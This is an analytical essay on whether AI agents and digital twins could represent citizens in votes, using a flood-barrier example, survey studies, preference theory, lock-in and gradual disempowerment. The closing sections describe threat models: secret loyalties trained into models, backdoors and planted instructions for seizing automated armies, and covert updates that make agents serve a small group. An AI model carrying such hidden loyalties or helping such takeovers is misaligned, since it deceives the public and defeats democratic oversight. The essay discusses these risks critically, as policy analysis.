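Unequal accuracy also biases the result. In an evenly divided electorate, if the agents correctly predicted the votes of 80% of people on the left and 70% of people on the right, the left would win by 55% to 45%. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. Some models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. If everyone's agent used the same model and favoured whichever option came first, the order on the ballot could decide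 the vote.

### Later tests

The models in the Brazilian study are several generations old, and agents today can draw on far more information about their owners. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how much the extra information helps. They built digital twins of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In 19 new studies, the people and their twins answered the same questions, and the researchers measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article.

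Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
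| A language model that knew nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A language model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A language model given more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.748 is a modest improvement. Adding the hundreds of extra answers to the demographic facts made almost no difference to accuracy. It raised the correlation, but the correlation remained weak.

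Averaging the twins' answers did not cancel out their errors. The twins' average typically differed from the people's average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers estimated that the twins' average was about as good a guide to the group as the answers of ten real people. A city could therefore get a better picture of its residents' views by phoning a few dozen of them.

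Earlier studies were more encouraging. In one, twins based on two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to a standard American survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers later. Peng and colleagues point out that the interviews may have covered similar topics to the test questions, and that models may have seen well-known surveys in training. The questions Peng and colleagues used were new, as most proposals before a council would be. But many of them were not about politics, and none of the twins could ask the people they represented about the subject first.

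Interviewing users about the topic first does seem to help. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues measured how similar the agents' opinions were within each discussion, on a scale where 1 means most similar. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions followed topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. Still, the most likely explanation is that when agents lacked information about their users' views, the underlying model fell back on its own default patterns. The resulting errors would then skew every user's stated opinion in the same direction.

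Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Statements from Habermolt's usual method were rated the most representative of the agents' views, but they were vague and scored about 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored between 3 and 4. AI judges did all the scoring, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. One judge found the specific statements more representative than a baseline in 26% of comparisons, and the other in 87%. There is little reason to rely on the representativeness scores until users rate the statements themselves.

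### Filling in for people who abstain

A more modest use of AI representatives is to stand in for people who do not vote. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 election scenarios, using data from three American national elections and a 2023 vote in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents decided which of 33 local projects to fund with 50,000 francs.

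The simulated voters did well when there were only two options. They scored 84.5% for the American elections, on a measure based on how often the AI and the person agreed about pairs of options. For Aarau, they scored 28% in a survey held before the vote and less than 6% in the vote itself. An AI that can predict which of two presidential candidates someone prefers may therefore be poor at predicting which playground or festival that person would fund.

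The collective results matched much better, especially under proportional voting rules. Under the standard rule, the city funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Aarau instead used equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters. With 1,703 voters, each controlled about 29 francs, which could go only to projects they had voted for. A project costing 1,500 francs needed about 50 supporters who had not yet spent their share. In *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, Pournaras (2025) reports that equal shares funded 17 projects, while the standard rule would have funded 7.

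Under equal shares and a similar rule, the results of simulated and real votes had an average agreement score of about 70%. This was clearly higher than under the standard rule, even when the researchers compared equal numbers of winning projects. Much of this stability comes from the voting rule. A cheap project needs few supporters, so it tends to win no matter who votes. When 80% of voters abstained and nobody replaced them, equal shares still funded 84% of the same projects. The agreement between simulated and real results is therefore weak evidence that the AI understood the voters.

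To test the effect on turnout, Majumdar and colleagues removed the votes of people who resembled likely abstainers and substituted simulated votes. These people had little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. Of 252 voters, 126 counted as having little interest in politics. Simulating votes for 94 of them reversed more of the change that abstention caused in the result than simulating votes for people chosen at random, by up to 50% under equal shares. The advantage was about 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for people with low trust. Some projects that had lost because their supporters did not vote won again.

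The researchers do not recommend replacing people who abstain. They have in mind only those who want to take part but face some obstacle, and Pournaras concludes that real participation is irreplaceable. But a city cannot tell from an empty ballot why someone left it empty. A resident who distrusts the council may stay at home in protest, and a simulated vote would include her in the process she is rejecting. For people with weak digital skills, the city could offer paper ballots or help at the library and collect their actual votes.

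### A predicted vote and an authorised one

Even if a polling firm knew for certain that a woman in the riverside district would vote for the barrier, it would have no right to fill in her ballot. Until she votes, she can change her mind, leave the ballot blank or stay home, and if she votes, she shares responsibility for the result. An engineer who defends an AI representative only by its accuracy makes the mistake Estlund found in the case for expert rule, which is to assume that being correct gives someone the right to act.

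Defenders of AI representatives can reply that the agent's authority comes from its owner's permission. Shareholders already appoint proxies to vote for them, and citizens elect members of parliament who cast thousands of votes without asking them. These representatives keep their authority even when they misjudge what people want. A citizen could have more control over an agent than over a member of parliament, because she could change her own vote on a single bill without waiting for the next election.

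This reply works for agents that people have knowingly appointed and can overrule, but not for a model of the whole public or a digital twin that a company builds from someone's data. It would also fail if the city gave everyone an agent by default, since a resident who had never heard of her agent could hardly have authorised it.

Permission also means little if the owner never checks what the agent does. If an agent cast a thousand votes a year, checking each for one minute would take almost 17 hours. On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may not have cared about an experimental website, and they might check a vote about their own homes more carefully. But since so many of the opinions sounded alike, the agents are unlikely to have captured nearly everyone's views.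 When users did correct their agent's memory, the opinions it had already submitted elsewhere did not change.

Even careful owners could miss the errors that matter most, which are those that many agents share. In the earlier example, 2,600 agents voted for the move although their owners wanted the barrier. Each owner would see only one wrong vote and might assume it was a chance error. To detect the pattern, the city could ask a random sample of residents to vote before seeing their agent's choice, then publish how often agents and owners differed, by side and by district. If the errors favoured one side by more than the margin of victory, the city would have to hold the vote again without agents.

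Inspection conflicts with the secret ballot, however. If an agent can show its owner how it voted, an employer or a violent husband can demand to see the vote too. Lavi responds to privacy worries by noting that armies and banks protect digital secrets, and that people now share their political views freely. But better security would not help someone whose husband is standing beside her, and many people who discuss politics online still need to be able to vote differently from what they say. Estonia lets online voters vote again later and counts only the last vote, so someone who votes under pressure can replace that vote in private. A city with AI agents would need a similar safeguard.

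The safest arrangement is for the agent to fill in a draft ballot that counts only when the agent's owner confirms it. The owner might spend a minute on it instead of an evening, and the vote would still be her own. People who did not confirm their ballots would not be counted, so low turnout would remain a problem, but it would be visible. Low and colleagues warn that agents that misrepresent their users could distort decisions while "creating the appearance of broad participation". The city could let agents vote without confirmation on which drains to repair first, if their owners had agreed to that, but require confirmed ballots before moving anyone out of the riverside district.

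## Whether such systems would fix people's preferences in place

An owner's permission doesn't settle which of her preferences an AI representative should follow. She may tell the council one thing, act as though she wanted another, and change her mind after a month of thought. Majorities do the same. A system that followed the wrong preferences, or failed to update them, could govern a city by views its residents never held or had since given up.

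### Four versions of what residents want

A stated preference is what people say they want. Suppose 55% of the flood city's residents say in a survey that they want the barrier.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from people's behaviour. Most homeowners in the city don't buy flood insurance, and buyers pay almost as much for a house by the river as for one on the hill. Some people go without insurance because they can't afford it, but an economist might still infer from this behaviour that residents put little value on flood protection, and recommend the cheapest plan, which is to raise the riverside houses on stilts.

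A predicted preference is what a model expects people to choose. If voters rejected nearly every large tax rise in the city's last twenty referendums, a model trained on those results might predict that 53% would vote for the move once they saw the barrier's cost on the ballot.

An informed preference is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Residents who learned that the barrier would need rebuilding after forty years might favour the move. If they also spent a week in the district, they might favour the barrier again.

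An AI could therefore present the barrier, the stilts or the move as what the majority of the same residents wants. A resident can correct her survey answer or vote against the model's prediction. But if she rejects a claim about her informed preference, someone can always reply that she does not know enough yet. Stated preferences have a different weakness, because they can rest on factual mistakes. If most people who asked for the barrier thought it would cost a tenth of its real price, building it would not give them what they wanted.

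### What people would want after long reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed one of the most extreme versions of the idea of informed preferences. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to take box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

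Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligent AI would work this out from a detailed model of people's minds and act where their extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might win over a weak and confused preference of 60%, so this would not be majority rule. Yudkowsky thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because what people would want after very long reflection might make no sense to them now. He had doubts about including these rules in the first version of the system.

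One objection is that whoever defines the idealisation decides the result. "Knowing more" could mean reading the engineers' reports or meeting the riverside families. Some residents wish they were thriftier and others wish they were kinder. Before the AI could extrapolate anything, its programmers would have to decide which information to add, how long the imagined reflection should last, and which of these wishes to count.

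Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He writes that the programmers choose the starting point, that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final results, and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He hopes to limit the damage by letting the first definition replace itself if extrapolation shows that people would reject it. He also suggests that programmers follow the advice they would give to people whose values they detest. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who worry about their own mistakes and wonder how to advise an atheistic American Jew writing the same program. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, so they might tell him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, and then do so themselves.

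This test rules out definitions that specify which side wins. It doesn't help in choosing between two even-handed definitions, such as a week of imagined reflection and ten years of it, although that choice might determine whether the barrier or the move wins. A system may also miss some errors in its first definition if it uses that same definition to look for them.

Yudkowsky recommended a much stricter limit for people helping other people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his helpers should accept his decision, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thought different precautions applied to a superintelligence. A city with today's AI would do better to keep the limit he set for humans. The city could tell residents what the system predicts they would want if they knew more, and why, and then let them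 vote.

### A majority that goes in circles

Even an AI that knew exactly what every resident wanted might not find a majority preference. Suppose the residents rank three plans as follows.

| What the group cares about most | Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the neighbourhood | 40% | Barrier | Stilts | Move |
| Saving money | 35% | Stilts | Move | Barrier |
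| Ending the danger for good | 25% | Move | Barrier | Stilts |

Of the city's voters, 65% prefer the barrier to the stilts, 75% prefer the stilts to the move, and 60% prefer the move to the barrier. Whichever plan the city chooses, a majority would prefer another. Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785, in the same book as his jury theorem.

The order of votes can then decide the winner. If the city first votes between the stilts and the move, the stilts win and then lose to the barrier. If it starts with the barrier and the stilts, the barrier wins and then loses to the move. If it starts with the move and the barrier, the move wins and then loses to the stilts. The plan that enters last always wins, so an AI that set the order could choose the result without changing anyone's mind or miscounting a vote.

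Collecting full rankings does not solve the problem, because different ways of combining them can produce different winners. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, the stilts win with 110 points per hundred residents, against 105 for the barrier and 85 for the move. Under the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, the barrier wins, because the method in effect discards the move's win over the barrier, the narrowest of the three victories. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings of three or more options must violate at least one of a short list of modest requirements.

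Cycles cannot arise if residents judge the plans on a single scale, such as cost, and each prefers the plan closest to their ideal. They become possible when people care about several things, as they do here. The city could have its residents agree on a voting rule before anyone knows which plan would win under it, and the AI could report any cycle it finds.

### The entrenchment objection

Critics of AI representatives fear that even if the city does find out what the majority wants, the majority would then find it harder to form different preferences. The system would have learned from past opinions, and it might influence the opinions it later measures. Residents might stop arguing about public questions, and so have fewer occasions to form new views. The system might also keep enforcing rules whose supporters had died or changed their minds. Each of these could contribute to lock-in,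 a state in which values become very hard to change.

American opinion on marriage between Black and white people is a hard test because few attitudes have changed so much. The polling company Gallup has asked about it since 1958. The table uses figures from *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (Carroll, 2007).

| Year | Approve | Disapprove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | 4% | 94% |
| 1968 | 20% | 73% |
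| 1978 | 36% | 54% |
| 1991 | 48% | 42% |
| 1997 | 64% | 27% |
| 2007 | 77% | 17% |

Approval had reached 94% by 2021, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021). The wording of the question changed over the years, and Carroll's article gives two different versions of the 1958 wording. These inconsistencies are a reason not to rely on small differences between years, but they could hardly account for a change this large.

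If a system had issued marriage licences based on what most people approved of in 1958, it would have refused interracial couples everywhere. That would have been worse than the actual law, since many states already allowed these marriages. If the system had never updated, it would still be refusing them today.

But the result depends on which question the system asked. Gallup (2017) reports that in January 1965, 48% of Americans approved of laws making marriage between Black and white people a crime, and 46% disapproved. Many people who disliked such marriages evidently did not want them to be a crime. The result also depends on where the system asked. Among Southern whites, 72% approved of the laws, compared with 42% of whites elsewhere, so a system that followed local majorities would probably have kept the bans in the South and dropped them in much of the rest of the country.

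Human majorities were also slow to correct the injustice. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage in 1967, in *Loving v. Virginia*, and 73% of Americans still disapproved of such marriages a year later. The AI system should therefore be compared with everything that helped to change the law and people's minds, including courts, protest and couples who married anyway.

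### Learning from past opinion

All training data come from the past, so they can miss later changes of opinion. The marriage figures suggest that many people changed their own minds, and that opinion did not shift only because younger people replaced older people who died. If so, a system could not rely on learning each new voter's views once. In 1991, no age group in Gallup's figures had an approval rate above 64%. By 2021, 91% of people aged 50 and over approved, and all of them had been at least about 20 in 1991. Unless deaths and immigration explain the difference, more than a quarter of them had changed their minds. An AI agent that learned its owner's opinion in 1991 and never asked again would have misrepresented many of them.

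The simplest remedy is to consult people again at regular intervals and make the results binding on the system. This leaves most control with the majority, but it takes up people's time, and those who don't respond lose influence to those who do. Whoever writes the questions also gains some power. In the 1960s, asking Americans only whether they approved of interracial marriage would have given a very different impression from asking whether it should be a crime.

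Surveying people again can correct a system's outdated record of what the majority thinks, but it doesn't help when the majority's current view is unjust. A new survey in 1968 would have shown that most Americans still disapproved.

### When people stop arguing

Many people have no firm view on a public question until they have to vote on it. A resident on the hill may see moving the district as a matter of money until her neighbour's nanny speaks at a public meeting. The nanny may work out why the neighbourhood matters to her only because she has to explain it. If AI agents settled the question in a few seconds, they would vote according to the opinions their owners held before hearing anyone else, and the record of that vote would become training data for the next one.

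The agents could exchange reasons for hours, but this would change the residents' minds only if they heard about it. Polls cannot show how much public argument changed American views on marriage. Still, if nobody had needed to discuss marriage law, people would have had fewer opportunities to rethink it.

The city could require a month of public discussion before an important vote, then ask residents to confirm or change their agent's draft ballot. Agents could show their owners the best argument on the other side, which many people never hear now. But residents with free time and confidence would have more influence over the discussion, and few people would want to take part more than several times a year. The council or the system would therefore have to choose which votes to open to discussion. This is a form of agenda control, so residents would need a way to demand a discussion themselves,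 for example by petition.

### An AI that measures its own influence

AI systems can be highly persuasive, so the preferences a system measures this year may partly be ones it produced last year. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a similar loop for beliefs that can be true or false. In the flood city, the AI might estimate how high a once-in-a-century flood would rise, partly from what residents believe. Residents ask the AI and adjust their estimates, and the AI learns from the adjusted estimates. Each resident treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier opinion, so she counts that opinion twice.

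The model has one AI and N − 1 people, who all keep collecting new but imperfect evidence. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's reported belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 0 means ignoring the belief, and a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group almost certainly fails to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Confidence is multiplied by this product each time it goes from the AI to the people and back. If the product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and soon outweighs any new evidence, so the group becomes ever more certain of an answer that came from early chance errors. If it is below 1, new evidence eventually outweighs the recycled confidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough for lock-in.

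That threshold is low only if λ₁ stays the same as the number of people grows. If the AI took an average instead, giving each of the N − 1 people a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people trust each individual less in a larger group, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. Values may be more vulnerable than beliefs about floods, because a city can't check its values by measuring the river.

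The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an expert authority, which secretly got its views from the group. On all four topics tested, the simulated people's views converged near one extreme. Real people might resist much more, since these were language models with no new evidence to consider.

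Qiu and colleagues also analysed about a year of conversations from a public website that gave people access to ChatGPT, with 167,062 users. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage. It also concerns which concepts people mentioned, so it cannot show that their opinions became more alike.

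A city could check for this loop by regularly surveying a random group of residents who had not discussed an issue with the AI. If their views differed sharply from everyone else's, the system might be changing people's opinions. The survey would take no power from the majority if the city used it only as a warning. But if the city followed the group's answers instead of the vote, a few hundred people would overrule everyone who had used the AI, including people it had only given information.

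### Rules that outlast their supporters

Old laws often remain because nobody gets round to repealing them. Alabama kept a ban on interracial marriage in its constitution until a referendum in 2000, 33 years after the Supreme Court had made it unenforceable, and about 40% of voters still wanted to keep it. Human enforcement of an unpopular law tends to weaken over time, as police lose interest and juries refuse to convict. Software can enforce a rule just as strictly after fifty years, even if hardly anyone still supports it.

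The city could deal with this directly by making every instruction to the AI lapse after ten years unless residents renew it. A majority that still wanted a rule would have to win again, and in a deadlocked council a determined minority could end a popular rule by blocking its renewal. Expiry could also hurt vulnerable people, for instance if the riverside families' right to compensation came up for renewal in a year when the city was short of money. A city might therefore give protections longer terms than restrictions, but residents would often disagree about whether a rule, such as one that stops the families from selling to developers, was a protection or a restriction.

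### Averages that hide minorities

Even a system with perfectly current data can be wrong about a minority. If a model predicted the wrong choice for the 5% of residents who live by the river and the right one for everyone else, it would be 95% accurate, and its developers might be satisfied with it.

The marriage polls have the same problem. In 1968 the national approval rate was 20%, but according to Carroll it was 17% among white Americans and 56% among Black Americans. Most respondents were white, so the national figure barely reflected the majority approval among Black Americans. Gallup has no separate figures for Black Americans from 1958, so no system built on that year's poll could have recovered their views from it.

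Using a separate average for each group helps, but a model may then assign the same opinion to everyone in a group. Gallup found that in 1965 nearly three in ten Black Southerners favoured laws against interracial marriage. An AI that treated all Black Southerners as opposed to the laws would have misrepresented that minority.

Current language models can misrepresent the views of the groups they are asked to speak for. In 2025 Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When they asked a model to answer as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders thought the group would say than to what members said. The answers also varied less than those of real members. The researchers trace the first problem to training text that rarely identifies its author, which mixes outsiders' descriptions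 of a group with its members' own writing. They attribute the second to training that rewards the most likely answer, which pushes out less common views within a group. Changing the prompts and settings reduced both problems but did not remove them.

Evidence from 2026 is less direct. The Habermolt agents that wrote from memory produced very similar opinions, but nobody has tested whether minorities lost more than others. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) examined the internal workings of three older open models and found that they tended to represent people more as independent individuals than as holders of roles in a community. If newer models do the same, they might misread a resident who thinks about the move mainly as a member of her congregation. But the study did not measure anyone's opinions.

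Even with better data, the majority could still outvote the families. One remedy is the economist Alessandra Casella's proposal of "storable votes", which let people cast more votes on the decisions that matter most to them. Suppose the city makes twenty decisions and gives each of its 100,000 residents twenty votes to divide among them. If the 5,000 people in the riverside district put all their votes on the barrier, they cast 100,000. If everyone else opposes the barrier but casts one vote on each decision, they cast 95,000 against it, and the barrier wins. The others could defeat it by concentrating their own votes, but they would have fewer left for other decisions.

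Proportional methods like this make the majority lose some decisions it would otherwise have won. They also rely on each group mainly wanting to protect its own interests. A small group of residents who hated the riverside families could put all their votes on evicting them.

### What a majority may not decide

There may be some matters that a majority should not decide. The blogger Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, distinguishes two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy gives people with very different beliefs some control over how they are governed, without letting any group force its way of life on the rest. Homogenising democracy means trying to discover the true values the majority holds, "either publicly or secretly", and building all of society around them. In Masley's example, a town is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, and the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque.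 If the town votes on every new building, voters will probably reject the mosque.

The word "secretly" links this danger to informed preferences. If an AI claims that everyone would agree once they understood, those who still disagree can seem merely ignorant, and the majority may feel free to disregard them.

Masley also objects to making AI models match majority opinion. He argues that such a model would give uncertain answers about evolution and be more conservative than many people who call for democratic AI expect. He cites a poll in which more Americans had a positive view of Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, than a negative one, and he is glad that the main chatbots' answers don't reflect that view. His preference for the chatbots' values does not show that those values are right. But people can choose between chatbots, so there is less reason to make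 every chatbot express the same view.

The contrast helps less with the flood barrier. Muslims can have a mosque while Catholics keep their churches, but the city cannot build a barrier only for those who want one. A pluralist would still insist on some limits, such as fair compensation for anyone who has to move. These limits need legal protection, or the next majority could remove them.

Protected rights take more control from the majority than regular consultation does, because a court can overrule the majority no matter how often it votes. The *Loving* decision overruled the majority for a good cause. But in 1883 the same court had upheld an Alabama law that punished unmarried interracial couples more harshly than other couples, so taking a question away from the majority does not guarantee a just answer. Rights can also lock in the values of the people who wrote them.

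Yudkowsky considered a similar problem when he asked why a superintelligence should not give each person their own wish, to avoid a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority". He replied that programmers would first have to decide who counts as an individual and how to resolve conflicting wishes, and that nobody could correct their mistakes later. A collective system could choose to become an individual one, but he saw no way back. The same reasoning supports making rights hard but not impossible to amend. For example, a city could require two votes several years apart, so that only a majority that outlasted a brief panic could change a right.

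### AIs that revise their own values

Bentham's Bulldog argues that the way to avoid locking in present values is to hand power to AIs that revise their values through moral reflection. He says values will change greatly over long periods unless someone prevents it by force, as the ancient Egyptians would have done if they had imposed their values on every later society. Without guidance, values will drift towards whatever spreads most easily, which may be neither what people value now nor what is right. He adds that leaving power with humans also risks lock-in, because humans have maintained harmful institutions for very long periods.

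A reflective AI in charge of marriage law in 1958 might have legalized interracial marriage nationwide immediately, nine years before the Supreme Court did and more than thirty years before most Americans approved. No system that follows majority opinion could have done this, however often it polled people. But developers would have had to train the AI on the writing of a society in which almost everyone disapproved of interracial marriage. The AI might have reasoned that this prejudice was wrong, or it might have found more sophisticated arguments for it.

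Of all the remedies for lock-in, this one would reduce popular control the most. Even if it succeeded, the AI would change its values when it, rather than the public, found an argument convincing. If most residents came to want something new for reasons the AI considered poor, nothing would change. Bentham's Bulldog would also allow AIs to fix their values permanently once they were certain enough that those values were right, and people might have no way to check whether that certainty was justified.

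A human veto can also entrench old values. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the future an AI was about to create and approve or reject it. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. He thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there, so a judge from 1800 might have rejected that future. Yudkowsky leaves open whether his plan needs such a judge. He expects people's direct votes to count for more as they become wiser, but until then the system would decide when their votes reflected what they really wanted.

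Stefan Torges raises a different worry in the subtitle of a November 2026 essay for Forethought: "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." An AI might work through a century of moral argument in an afternoon, but people would not have lived through the changes that would make its conclusions their own.

That need not rule out decisions that most people don't yet support. After the Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans on interracial marriage, approval of such marriages kept rising, from 20% in 1968 to 36% in 1978. But Americans who disagreed with the court could still criticise the judges, vote for presidents who would appoint different ones, and campaign to amend the constitution. People living under a reflective AI would need comparable ways to challenge its decisions, including those it made with high confidence.

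## Whether such systems would entrench those who control them

Ways to challenge a decision are worth little if the people in charge can decide who may use them. In *The Power of the Multitude*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg bases his defence of democracy on this danger. He accepts that most voters know little about policy, and he doubts that the jury theorem or the work of Hong and Page can make up for this. He would keep competitive elections and universal suffrage because they make state capture harder, where one group uses the power of the state for its own ends at everyone else's expense.

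### Elections without wise voters

Bagg compares elections with two ways of giving power to the wise. One is the political meritocracy that the philosopher Daniel A. Bell defends, in which officials rise on merit and the top leaders never face a competitive election. Bagg objects that political merit is a vague standard, so leaders can promote their allies, hold back their critics and call both decisions judgements of merit. Elected leaders also try to tilt the rules in their favour, but they might lose the next election to rivals who would then do the same to them. Opposition parties can organise resistance, and many lawyers and journalists believe in the rules for their own sake. In a meritocracy, the leaders' restraint would depend mostly on such beliefs.

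Under the other alternative, Brennan's exam for voters, a party with a narrow majority could set an exam that its own supporters tend to pass. The new electorate would favour that party, which could then adjust the exam again. Bagg compares this to gerrymandering, drawing electoral districts to suit one party. Gerrymandering is limited because it can only divide up a fixed population of voters, whereas an exam changes who can vote.

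Bagg also argues that such schemes would bring little benefit, since people who know more about politics are not much better at choosing between parties. That argument would fail if an AI judged better than everyone, but his argument about power would remain. Someone would still have to certify the AI as the best judge, set its aims and decide when to replace it. "Good judgement" about whether a neighbourhood should survive is at least as vague as political merit. The council of a flood-prone city, with friends in property development, could choose the model that recommends clearing the riverside and defend its choice by citing the model's excellent flood forecasts.

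The councillors would want to stay in power, and the engineers might too, even if the AI itself had no such wish, as a defender of AI rule could argue. The city could take the AI's advice and keep its elections, so it would have to weigh any further gain from abolishing them against the risk of never being able to remove whoever controlled the AI.

### What stands behind a vote

This defence of elections assumes that a government has to leave when it loses, but votes alone cannot force it out. If a defeated mayor stayed in office, the police might ignore her orders, clerks might stop work, and residents might strike or refuse to pay taxes. Bagg counts armed rebellion among the opposition's last resorts. Governments that lose usually leave without any of this, partly because they know it could happen.

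*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could take away the leverage citizens have over their governments. Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for skilled workers and a motivated army gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights, and even dictators have needed police who would obey. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from the companies that ran them. If machines also did the policing, it would not have to worry about officers refusing orders, and it might predict a protest and stop it before it began. Citizens could still vote, but a government could ignore the result without losing the labour, revenue or policing it needed.

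David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He attributes the rise of liberal democracy mainly to competition. In his account, countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power ended up with better armies and richer economies.

States that rely on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. Kulveit and colleagues report that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that rulers with oil money can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. It also still taxes its people and depends on their work, so it is only a partial test.

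Pensioners are another awkward case for the argument. Most of them neither work nor serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. People's votes can evidently still matter after they stop working, at least while many others still work. But no democracy has ever had a population in which almost nobody worked or served in the army.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that making up for lost wages by paying everyone a share of what AI produces could make the political problem worse, because people would depend on the state for their income and the state would no longer need their taxes. A council that paid every household in the flood city a monthly allowance could threaten to cut it before a difficult vote.

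### Losing influence with or without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues call the slow loss of human influence gradual disempowerment. It can happen without anyone planning it, as when a company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, or a ministry does it to save money. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described to Zershaaneh Qureshi how this might look in the United States. Elections would continue, but the small party groups that nominate candidates would increasingly rely on AI systems run by big technology companies, and those systems would favour candidates who approved of the companies. The candidates would compete to offer the best handouts, while a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment.

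*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that traditional coups need many conspirators, while a small group with very advanced AI might manage without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an automated army, including backdoors, cyberattacks and instructions that insiders have planted. A company could also gain power it never planned to seize if a government came to depend on its AI for critical operations, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*.

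The two dangers call for different remedies. Strict control over who may reprogram the flood city's police drones could stop a mayor from staging a coup, but it would not help residents whose council no longer needed anything from them, even if every drone obeyed the law. Hadshar expects the two dangers to reinforce each other, because people who have lost their economic leverage are less able to resist a coup, and people who cannot make sense of events may not notice one.

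*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička says they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that counters it, such as political movements against AI. This is a fair criticism of the main story in the gradual disempowerment paper, but Duvenaud does expect protest. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to agitate, governments would feel forced to restrict civil liberties. If he is right, protests meant to protect people's freedom could cause them to lose it sooner.

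The American elections of November 2026 support Jedlička's view that voters would react. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The Democrats won both houses of Congress and promised to investigate AI companies, which suggests that an election can still put pressure on the people who control AI.

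That pressure may not be enough to change the law. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. But President Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. By Lau and colleagues' figures, a united Democratic party would still need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. The election also cannot test the claim about leverage, because the American government still depends on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

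### Where someone could take control

Someone could bias the flood city's AI representatives through their training, their updates, the computers that host them, the agenda or the vote count.

The developer's influence begins with training. When an agent knows little about its owner's views, it falls back on the underlying model's habits, as seems to have happened on Habermolt. A developer could also build in a secret loyalty, which would be worse than leaving a bias uncorrected, because the AI would appear to serve the public while covertly working for a small group. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises research on this by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. Since developers can copy a model as often as they like, a whole AI workforce and every resident's agent could derive from a few compromised systems.

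An update can make a faithful agent unfaithful overnight. Its notes about its owner would look the same, but the new version could interpret them differently.

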